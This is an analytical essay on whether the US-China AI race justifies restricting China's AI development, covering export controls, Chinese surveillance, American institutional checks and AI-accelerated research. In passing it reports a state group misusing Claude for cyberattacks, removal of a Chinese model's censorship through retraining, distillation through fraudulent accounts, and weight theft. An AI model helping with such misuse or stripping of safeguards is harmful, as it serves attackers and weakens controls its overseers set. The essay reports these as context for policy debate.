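# Does the US-China AI race justify pre-emptive restriction? The case for and against blocking China's AI to prevent its misuse

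## The argument, step by step

Companies in the United States and China train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2022 the American government has limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and much of the American debate over AI policy is now about how much further to go. Many officials, executives and commentators who want to go further accept the restriction argument, which is that the Chinese government would use very advanced AI to do harm, so the United States should block or slow China's development of it now, before the harm can occur. "Restriction" here means any measure that slows a rival's AI, including trade rules, limits on who may use American models, and sabotage.

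The argument has supporters near the top of the American government. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this view of the danger in June 2026. Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument, including the claim that China is racing at all.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as skilled humans at most or all cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at that work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, he compared it to a country of ten million people who are all Nobel-level polymaths. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, according to The Straits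 Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An American official who uses the phrase may therefore mean much more ordinary systems.

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. It matters because of scaling laws, which describe how models get better, fairly smoothly, at a wide range of tasks when they are trained with more computing power. Amodei illustrates this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Better methods produce a better model for the same money, but companies have tended to spend the savings on still larger training runs. If this is right, a country short of chips falls behind even when its engineers are excellent.

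Export controls are legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, in this case advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026, the best AI chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia. The Straits Times reported that the Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November, including those for data centres outside China where Chinese firms rent computing power.

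A developer short of chips can turn to distillation, which means putting many questions to another developer's model and training its own model on the answers. This reproduces some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes distillation as one form of "drafting", a term from cycling for riding behind the leader to meet less wind. Chinese labs can also draft by copying methods that American labs have already proved, reading their researchers' blog posts, or stealing. The article puts the frontier lag, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be thirteen to fourteen if Chinese labs could not draft.

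### The six premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gives the fullest statement of the fear in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to build it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, a line that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes as typical. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", because Chinese projects could become able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes that passage and finds the argument "more asserted than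 demonstrated". He has a point about the form, since proponents tend to go from "China is authoritarian" and "China might lead" straight to catastrophe without stating several steps in between.

With the missing steps put in, the argument runs:

1. Very powerful AI is coming soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains great and perhaps lasting power.
3. The Chinese government would use that power harmfully, and worse than the alternative holder would.
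4. China is trying to build such AI and could succeed.
5. Restriction can stop or delay it.
6. Restriction does less harm than it prevents.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing to AGI, and these match premises 1 to 4 fairly closely. Someone who accepts that there is a race must add premises 5 and 6 to conclude that the US should hold China back.

Premise 1 is a prediction about technology, and the argument depends on the word "soon". In January 2025, Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that one or two more years of scaling would probably be enough. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he conceded that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over ten to fifteen years, but called this almost irrelevant because he expected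 the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. Somebody who expects such AI in 2040 can accept all his facts about chips and still conclude that the controls would stop working before the critical period. That would leave only the ordinary case for not selling militarily useful equipment to a rival.

Premise 2 is also a prediction, about how the technology will change the balance of power. In its strong version, the leader gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which killed 292 people on the coalition side and tens of thousands on the Iraqi side. Amodei likens a three-year lead to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If the advantage is instead large but temporary, losing the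 race is much less frightening, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, because the winner cannot dominate everybody else and the others may catch up in time. On that view, some controls would still make sense, but not measures that risk a war.

Premise 3 makes three claims: a prediction about how Beijing would behave, a comparison with how the likely alternative, the American government or an American company, would behave, and a value judgement, on which both depend, about what counts as harm and to whom. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions. He relies on its record and on what superintelligence would offer any dictator, which is a robotic police force and army that never disobey, and so an end to coups and uprisings. If the prediction is right but the American alternative would behave no better, Americans still have a selfish reason to restrict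 China, since no state wants to be dominated, but Brazilians and Indonesians no longer have much reason to help.

If premise 3 fails completely, one argument remains that does not depend on misuse. In the September passage, Amodei also warned that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, meaning that an AI system might pursue something other than what its makers intended. This worry about accidents applies to any careless developer, and the incidents that alarmed him in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), happened at American companies, including his own.

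The fourth premise combines a claim about the present, that China is trying, with a prediction that it could succeed. If China is not trying, restriction is not urgent. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that an all-out American programme might then provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to counter. If China is trying but cannot succeed, restriction is a waste of effort. So the argument works only if China is strong enough to be dangerous but still depends enough on foreign technology for others to hold it back.

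Proponents disagree about whether a lack of advanced chips would hold China back. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that chips from an older manufacturing process, which China could already make, might well be good enough, and that China could outbuild the United States in electricity and steal the algorithms. Anthropic believes the shortage of compute is what holds Chinese labs back. If Aschenbrenner is right, premise 4 stands but premise 5 is doubtful, at least where it rests on chip controls. That may be why he put so much emphasis on securing American labs. If Anthropic is right, the controls work, but China is a smaller threat when it has only its own chips.

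Premise 5 is a prediction about policy, and predicting that restrictions will stop China is very different from predicting that they will delay it. Most proponents claim only delay. Amodei hoped that controls would produce a world with powerful AI only in the United States and allied countries, "at least temporarily", and thought a temporary lead might become durable if AI systems help to build better AI systems. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable" factor that could let China close the gap. The word "controllable" narrows the claim, because talent and electricity matter too, but Washington cannot withhold China's own engineers or power stations. The value of a delay also depends on how it is used. Amodei has suggested spending six months of a two-year lead on safety work, and Aschenbrenner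 would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Without premise 5, the case for restriction fails, though there could still be a case for speeding up AI development at home.

Premise 6 compares different kinds of harm, which requires a value judgement. Amodei says that the aim is to keep authoritarian states from military dominance and that everyone, China included, should have the benefits of AI in science and medicine. It is hard to see how chip controls could achieve both, since the same chip can serve a hospital or a drone programme. The controls therefore harm some people who threaten nobody, and they do so now, while the harm they are meant to prevent lies in the future and may never happen. The comparison should also include retaliation and a worse relationship with Beijing. If premise 6 is false, the other five premises give no reason to act, even if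 they are all true.

Someone who gives each of the first five premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance, because the probabilities multiply. A one-in-three chance of lasting domination by a hostile government would still justify a good deal, so this uncertainty does not refute the argument. Whether it justifies a particular measure depends on that measure's downsides, which vary enormously among the measures people defend with this argument.

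### Three different conclusions

People conclude from these premises that the United States should speed up its own AI, slow China's, or, though few say so openly, be ready to stop China's by force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that advocates of racing recommend the first two together, by lifting restraints on a country's own companies and hindering its rival's.

People who want America to stay ahead don't all support restricting China, and those who support restriction don't all want America to speed up. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary, and that he preferred to rely on holding back the adversary because acceleration leaves less time to be careful. By September 2026 he wanted American companies to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that in the same essay he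 asked Washington to sell China neither powerful AI chips nor chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. Nvidia, by contrast, argues that every chip it does not sell in China creates demand for its Chinese competitor Huawei. On that argument, someone who wants America to win can oppose restriction.

Force needs far more support than either. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner predicts "a big incentive" to disable the enemy's computing clusters in the last stretch before superintelligence. He does not recommend force, and neither do Amodei or Anthropic. Still, the strongest versions of premises 2 and 3 support it. If a few months' lead really meant permanent rule by a tyranny, requiring export licences would be a weak response. Chinese leaders could also make the same argument about the US.

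People in the AI debate usually call such action "pre-emptive", which is mostly a mistake. Strictly speaking, pre-emptive action responds to an imminent attack, as when a state strikes an army already massing to cross its border, while preventive action responds to a threat that may arise later. Mateusz writes of a "pre-emptive" Chinese strike to keep the United States from acquiring decisive AI, but no American attack is under way in his example, so the strike would be preventive. Export controls are also preventive, though far milder. An imminent attack is a much clearer justification than a possible one, so calling preventive measures "pre-emptive" makes them seem more clearly justified.

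### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published the most detailed recent version of the argument in May 2026. It says American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that acting soon could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic wants the government to close the gaps in export controls (smuggled chips, foreign data centres, chipmaking equipment), punish distillation, and promote exports of American AI.

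In the first scenario, Washington does this and the compute gap widens. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is still growing. When an American lab makes a large advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, Chinese AI firms find customers only in a small group of autocracies, and democracies have time to settle the rules for the technology. Washington also has more leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

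In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China partly compensates by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Chinese military hackers break into more critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer markets, offering cheaper, slightly weaker models. These data centres run on older Chinese chips, which China can spare for export because American chips meet some of its domestic demand.

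Anthropic describes a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race that one side wins for good. This is more cautious than the Action Plan's language or Aschenbrenner's, and it makes premise 2 easier to believe. It also weakens the argument somewhat, because if the contest never ends, a country that falls behind in 2028 can recover. Much of the argument's urgency therefore depends on Anthropic's reply that an early lead reinforces itself, because compute leads to better algorithms, which lead to better models, which help to build their successors.

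Anthropic also sells frontier AI, and its proposals would hamper Chinese competitors and help American companies to export. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is preparing to list its shares and is winning the commercial race it wants slowed. But it has also given up some customers. Chhabra testified that in September 2025 it cut off companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China or other restricted regions. Neither Anthropic's commercial interest nor its loss of customers settles whether the premises are true, but the interest is a reason to look for support from people who do not share it.

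The choice of scenarios also deserves suspicion. Both vary American policy and let everything else follow from it. Neither scenario covers the possibility that Chinese labs keep up despite tighter American controls, or that Beijing responds as the gap grows towards two years. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression, but Bauschard cites a warning that Chinese leaders who saw American companies nearing AGI might move against Taiwan, or disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became permanent.

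## What the Chinese government would do with advanced AI

Since nobody can observe how Beijing would use AI that does not exist yet, Premise 3 depends on how Chinese agencies use the AI they already have, and on a theory about what would change if that AI became much more capable. The evidence is very good on police surveillance inside China but much thinner on the army. Most of it also concerns people Beijing already governs, whereas Americans mostly worry about what Beijing would do to everybody else, so it takes a further argument to show that the evidence supports that worry.

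### What Chinese agencies do with AI now

Purchasing records are the best evidence about police surveillance, because police bureaus have little reason to invent purchases. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS, mapped purchases of surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the study drew on more than 300,000 government and company records. Kondi found that local police bureaus make most of the purchases, including AI that recognises people by their bodily features, and buy largely from Chinese distributors, especially the three largest telecoms companies. The "Five Poisons" are groups the Communist Party treats as existential threats, including ethnic and religious minorities and democracy activists. Kondi found the same kind of surveillance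 in Inner Mongolia, whose population is not on that list.

ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020, which record purchases but don't prove that the equipment works. The report described an unprecedented spending spree, but with coordination that was "partial at best" and uncertain results.

The equipment has since improved. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a 2026 Financial Times review of more than a dozen procurement documents, which found that local authorities are adding vision and language models to millions of old cameras. The new systems raise an alert when they detect erratic driving, trespassing, a crowd forming or someone who seems suicidal on a bridge. Public Security Minister Wang Xiaohong ordered the upgrade in 2024 after a string of violent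 attacks. Police in any country might want some of these alerts, but software that detects a crowd forming works equally well for spotting protests.

The Chinese government was able to censor the internet without modern AI. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) describes how it does this through licences, state-run chokepoints, real-name registration and rules that make companies liable for what users post, so that companies censor themselves. Chinese language models now come with restrictions too, though Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, mentions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the American company Perplexity once offered a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove the censorship. Better AI would make censorship cheaper and harder to evade, but the existing system already works fairly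 well.

The public evidence of Chinese hacking with AI comes largely from companies and governments that have reasons to publicise it. Anthropic states that the Communist Party already uses AI to hack corporations and government agencies. Its most detailed example is its own November 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The report is more believable because a company gains little from admitting that spies misused its product, but it also supports the policy Anthropic wants. Holding back Chinese labs would not have stopped these hackers, because they used an American model, though with an equally good Chinese model they would not have had to hide from the supplier.

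Anthropic also worries that the party would have had first access to a powerful hacking tool if a Chinese lab had been the first to build something like Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and combines software flaws on its own. Ding, in ChinAI, sees some merit in this worry, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a lab to share such discoveries with the government. According to a study he cites, the rules are vague about whom they cover and how serious a flaw must be to be covered, and the responsible ministry may be unable to handle all the reports.

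Anthropic says that the Chinese army is buying commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) points to Beijing's doctrine of military-civil fusion, which channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Both claims come from Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, but they are plausible because a large army would be likely to buy its country's best software. Ding doubts that the doctrine works as well as Americans fear. In a forthcoming paper, he finds China well behind the United States in sharing technologies, facilities and staff between military and industry. This doesn't undermine premise 3, which is about China's intentions rather than how well it carries them out. If the army is buying AI for drones and cyberattacks, it is preparing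 to fight with it, as the American army is.

### Exports of surveillance technology

Selling surveillance equipment would be an obvious way for Beijing to spread its system of government, if it wanted to. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, told Congress that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology, and warned that Chinese-style laws were spreading with it. But the number of countries doesn't show whether the technology made their governments more repressive, since some may have been just as repressive before buying it.

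Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, tried to measure how equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei affected digital repression. They studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used data from countries that had not received the equipment to estimate how much digital repression each recipient would have had without it, then compared this estimate with the actual level.

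In autocracies, the equipment raised internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring by 20 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 per cent of that gap. In Uganda, one of the cases studied, the government received a modest system of 20 cameras at 10 points in Kampala in 2015. By 2018, its security services were using Huawei technology to track the opposition politician Bobi Wine.

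Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect in democracies. This is reassuring about shutdowns, where the estimate for democracies is slightly negative, but less so about social media monitoring. For projects of at least $1 million, the monitoring estimate for democracies is about half that for autocracies, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The scores also come from V-Dem, which relies on expert judgement, and experts who know about a recent Huawei project in a country may rate its government more harshly.

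The same study weakens the idea of a campaign to export dictatorship. After controlling for other factors, it found that Huawei was no more likely to supply autocracies than democracies. Huawei sold to populous, poorer countries and to those that already received Chinese aid, and its fourth-largest customer was Costa Rica, a solid democracy. *The Beijing Effect*, by Erie and Streinz, also emphasizes demand from governments in emerging economies, which ask for Chinese infrastructure and copy Chinese data rules because they want faster development and control over their own data. Beijing therefore seems willing to sell to almost anybody, including dictators who will use the equipment against their opponents, which is harmful but is not a plan to spread dictatorship.

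### Doing without human enforcers

Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may end that dependence. That would be much worse than surveillance cameras, which alone would hardly justify trying to stop a country's AI. People are expensive to employ and sometimes refuse orders. In May 1989, Xu Qinxian, the general in command of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The party court-martialled him and sent in the army anyway. Human enforcers can therefore check a dictator, but only weakly unless many of them refuse at once.

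To remove that check, AI would have to take over several jobs. The first is surveillance, and there is good evidence that AI can do it. The Decoder reports that a manager at Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, told the Financial Times that police no longer need to go through footage by hand. An officer types in a description, such as a woman wearing a red hat, and the system finds the clips. The manager had a commercial interest in making this claim, but current models can easily do the task.

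Adding AI to the camera network is also cheap. Drawing on the same investigation, The Insider's *Китайские власти обновляют систему камер слежения за гражданами, внедряя в нее ИИ* reports that the network's first generation cost about 300 billion yuan, while twelve recent upgrade tenders ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. If all of China's roughly 2,800 counties and districts bought upgrades in that range, the total would be about 3 to 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the original cost. Twelve tenders are a small sample, but they suggest that the expensive part of the system already exists and that AI makes it more useful.

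The authorities are also trying to automate the next step, deciding who is a threat, and call this predictive policing. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, told the Financial Times that the older system was poor at predicting the intentions of people who were not already on a watch list. Nobody outside the police seems to know whether the new one is better. Accuracy may not matter much to a government that wants to frighten people, because someone who believes that a machine can spot disloyalty will behave carefully even if it can't.

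Once a surveillance system flags someone, people still have to act on the alert. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student from a Muslim minority, scanned her identity card at a shopping-mall checkpoint in 2019 and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded, and guards pulled her aside and detained her. Carter and Carter describe digital surveillance as a complement to informants and hired thugs, not a replacement for them. To replace the guards, Beijing would need robots or armed drones that can handle crowds and make arrests, and there is no evidence that it has nearly enough of them.

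The last requirement, obedience, would change politics most. A ruler who hands the work of a million police officers to AI still depends on whoever trains, updates and runs the system. That may be a few hundred engineers, who are easier to watch than a million officers but could do far more damage if they turned on him. The AI would also have to obey reliably in situations nobody had tested. If developers trained it to refuse to persecute people, that could act as a new check on the ruler, but Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 suggests that an owner can easily change what a model will do.

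The well-documented steps need only fairly ordinary AI, while there is almost no evidence yet of the steps that would make a dictatorship permanent. Police districts can buy today's upgrades from Hikvision and Huawei, and some just replace the servers that process video from their existing cameras. Kondi concluded that as China's own industry grows, sanctions on named foreign manufacturers affect less and less of the trade. Blocking frontier AI would therefore do little for people in Xinjiang now, though it might prevent the later steps, which probably need frontier AI.

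### Is this technological determinism?

Ding's main objection in ChinAI is that Anthropic treats technology as determining politics. He thinks we should worry about AI and surveillance, but that it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He compares this reasoning to the belief that the internet would bring democracy, except that the technology is now expected to bring repression. CSIS's *Techno-Authoritarianism* describes how American commentators once thought the Chinese Communist Party would bring about its own downfall by letting in satellite television and the internet, but the party adapted both to its own purposes.

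Ding supports the comparison by citing Mueller and Yoo, who studied Huawei's proposal for a new internet protocol called New IP. When Huawei took it to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, Western critics saw the proposal as an attempt to build censorship into the internet itself, and member states blocked it. Mueller and Yoo think commercial motives are an equally plausible explanation, because Beijing had spent a decade promoting the industrial uses New IP would serve and could already censor its own internet. In the passage Ding quotes, they argue that the existing internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, so a more controllable one should be no more likely to increase repression under governments "that have not already embraced authoritarianism".

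This qualification closely matches Carter and Carter's results, which show more repression in autocracies and no consistent effect in democracies. It suggests that China is unlikely to take over French or Brazilian politics through telecoms contracts. But it doesn't lessen the risk to Ugandans, and it doesn't apply to what Beijing does inside China.

The charge of determinism also works better against some parts of Anthropic's case than others. The claim that Chinese AI would carry authoritarian values wherever it went is deterministic, and the evidence on exports is against it. The point about enforcers instead concerns what a government whose aims we know fairly well would do if repression became easier and safer. CSIS's history supports that reasoning, because the party took a technology that was supposed to weaken it and used it for its own ends. Anyone who believes that politics shapes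 technology should expect the party to do the same with AI.

### Harmful compared with whom?

Premise 3 also requires that China would put advanced AI to worse uses than the likely alternative would. Chhabra told the Senate that whoever leads in AI will shape the century's global order, and that it matters enormously whether AI systems reflect democratic or authoritarian values. The alternative he has in mind is the United States, whose government also uses AI for war, surveillance and espionage.

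Apart from censorship and the persecution of minorities, much of what Anthropic's paper says the Communist Party does with AI also describes American conduct. The Pentagon began using AI to analyse drone footage in 2017 under Project Maven, and in February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Long before that raid, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Researchers also attribute Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, to the United States and Israel.

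Whether China would be more dangerous than the United States with advanced AI depends heavily on who is making the comparison. The Chinese government's record at home is far worse than the American government's, and the people who suffer from it would benefit if their government had less capable AI, even if other countries had more. For Brazilians or Indonesians, though, how either country treats its own citizens matters less than which would be more dangerous to them. China threatens Taiwan and presses its claims against its neighbours in the South China Sea, but it has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The United States has fought several since then, including the one with Iran that began in February 2026. Chhabra says that Beijing seeks "run-the-table dominance", but his main example is a trade policy meant to make China self-sufficient and other countries dependent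 on its products, which is evidence of economic ambition but doesn't show whether China would use AI to conquer anyone.

Opinion polls suggest that many people outside both countries separate a government's conduct at home from its conduct abroad. In 2025 Gallup asked people in more than 130 countries about the leadership of the major powers. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports median approval of 36 per cent and median disapproval of 37 per cent for China, against 31 and 48 per cent for the United States. Net approval (approval minus disapproval) was −1 for China and −15 for the United States, the lowest American figure on record. In 45 per cent of countries, more people disapproved than approved of each power.

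The United States does better than China when the question is about freedom. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) found that across 36 countries, a median of 39 per cent said the American government respects its people's personal freedoms, while 26 per cent said the same of the Chinese government. That lead has shrunk considerably since 2021. Axios' *China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds* (2026) reports that the share of Swedes who credit the United States with respecting freedoms fell from 61 to 27 per cent. It also reports that many respondents thought China more likely to promote peace and stability. But Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) found continuing worries about China's record on freedoms, conflict with its neighbours and interference in other countries.

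None of these surveys asked who should have superintelligence, and a country's popularity is a poor guide to whether it would use it well. American ratings also change with the president. Gallup's median was 49 per cent in Barack Obama's first year and 30 per cent in Donald Trump's. Still, much of the world apparently wouldn't welcome American leadership in AI, though proponents of restriction often suggest that it would.

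### Would American checks hold?

Proponents can fairly reply that an American president faces elections, courts and a free press, and can lose to any of them. Xi Jinping faces no election he could lose, and the party controls the courts and the press. Carter and Carter offer some evidence that such checks matter, since they attribute the harmless record of Huawei equipment in democracies partly to legislatures, courts and independent media. But they studied telecoms equipment that was sold up to 2017, mostly to governments that were not trying to escape those checks, and that still needed many human operators.

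The checks did end the bulk collection of phone records, but that took about fourteen years. The collection began in secret after the attacks of September 2001 and became public in 2013 because Snowden took documents to journalists. In 2015 an appeals court found it unlawful and Congress ended it. If Aschenbrenner and Amodei are right about how fast AI will develop, a government could do a great deal in fourteen years that no court could undo.

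In early 2026, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms, which barred it from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said that it planned neither, but wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier set the limits. When Anthropic refused to drop the terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

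It is very hard to imagine a Chinese lab publicly defying the People's Liberation Army, suing it and winning, even temporarily. That difference favours the United States. But the US government did try to punish a company for insisting on limits, and it could turn to other companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the ban, though it said the agreement contained similar limits.

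A deeper difficulty is that these checks also depend on people. Journalists learn about secret programmes from officials who talk. Courts have almost no police of their own and depend on the executive to obey them. An election removes a president only if soldiers and civil servants then take orders from the winner. If AI did most of the government's work, there would be fewer people to leak, resign or refuse an unlawful order. The enforcers argument was made about China, but it applies to other governments too. A US president may even benefit more than Xi from no longer needing human enforcers, because elections are a greater threat to him.

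An American takeover of this kind would still be harder. The president would have to overcome courts, states, rival companies and an opposition, which already exist and could anticipate the attempt, whereas the Chinese Communist Party faces no such obstacles. So it is reasonable to think the Chinese government is the more dangerous holder of advanced AI, particularly for people under its rule. How much more dangerous depends on whether American institutions limit the government's use of AI while it still needs people to carry out its orders. The American advantage that proponents of restriction rely on is largest today and would be smallest once AI could carry out those orders, which is the situation their argument concerns.

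## Whether the first country to get there would dominate the rest

The more power advanced AI would give a government, the more it matters which government would be more dangerous with it. In the strong version of premise 2, the government that holds it would get a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as a lead in technology and other areas large enough to achieve "complete world domination", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use his definition. That is a very high bar, since the United States could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons even with far stronger armed forces.

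### How a small lead might grow

The route to dominance starts inside AI companies. AI systems become good enough to do much of the work of AI research, so they help build systems that are even better at it. This is recursive self-improvement, and people who expect it to go very fast call it an intelligence explosion. A country that starts this process a few months early pulls further ahead. It can then run huge numbers of AI workers, which speed up its science and industry. Eventually its wealth and technology give it armed forces that nobody can resist.

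A small lead might not grow in this way. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of a Chinese one when its AI doubles the pace of its research. Six months later, the Chinese lab reaches the same point and doubles its own pace. By then the American lab has made what used to be a year's progress, so the gap in capability has doubled. But the Chinese lab can cover that gap in six months, because it is also working twice as fast. It stays six months behind however many more times the pace doubles, as long as both labs speed up equally on reaching the same capability.

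Self-improvement therefore makes each month of a lead worth more, but it doesn't by itself lengthen the lead. The lead grows only if the follower speeds up less than the leader did, perhaps because it has fewer chips to run AI systems that do research. Anthropic's argument that an early lead reinforces itself depends on China's shortage of compute as well as on self-improvement.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

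There is now fairly direct evidence from one company on whether AI speeds up AI development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that number.

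The true acceleration could be smaller, because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also have to take a lot on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's own assessments had been more cautious. In July 2026, it found that its model Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI, in effect a sustained doubling of its pace. That finding now looks out of date. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya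 Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in that assessment, read the report and thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Doubling the pace is still a long way from an intelligence explosion, and people remain in charge of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most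 important contributions to training models on its own.

The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up a company. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them around twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but even if the estimate were true of some tasks, the company would not move twelve times as fast. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and did not change the rest, all the work together would take 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

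Bottlenecks can disappear if AI learns to review the code too. METR saw no sign of one that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the study. The evidence supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research, and it makes further acceleration plausible. But it is almost no help in judging whether America's lead over China is growing, because METR studied one company and compared it with its own past. A Chinese lab with AI as capable as Anthropic's was six months ago might be getting the same help from it that Anthropic got then.

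Keeping models unreleased does favour the leader. Rivals could not distill the models that accounted for much of the acceleration while Anthropic's own researchers were using them, because Anthropic had not released them.

### Whether rivals could keep up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might let a country dominate others that have only today's AI, but they doubt that anybody will get that far ahead of a determined rival. AI capability can be pictured as a series of numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level the leader can dominate a country one level behind. But dominance may require level 30 against a rival at level 15. A lab with a six-month lead would be fifteen levels ahead only if it climbed two and a half levels a month.

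A rival government could also close most of the gap overnight by stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it had the skill and chips to use them. A common scale grades AI companies' security from 1 to 5, where a company at level 5 could withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put today's companies at 2 or 3 and think a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to 4 or 5. A rival could also slow the leader down by sabotaging its data centres.

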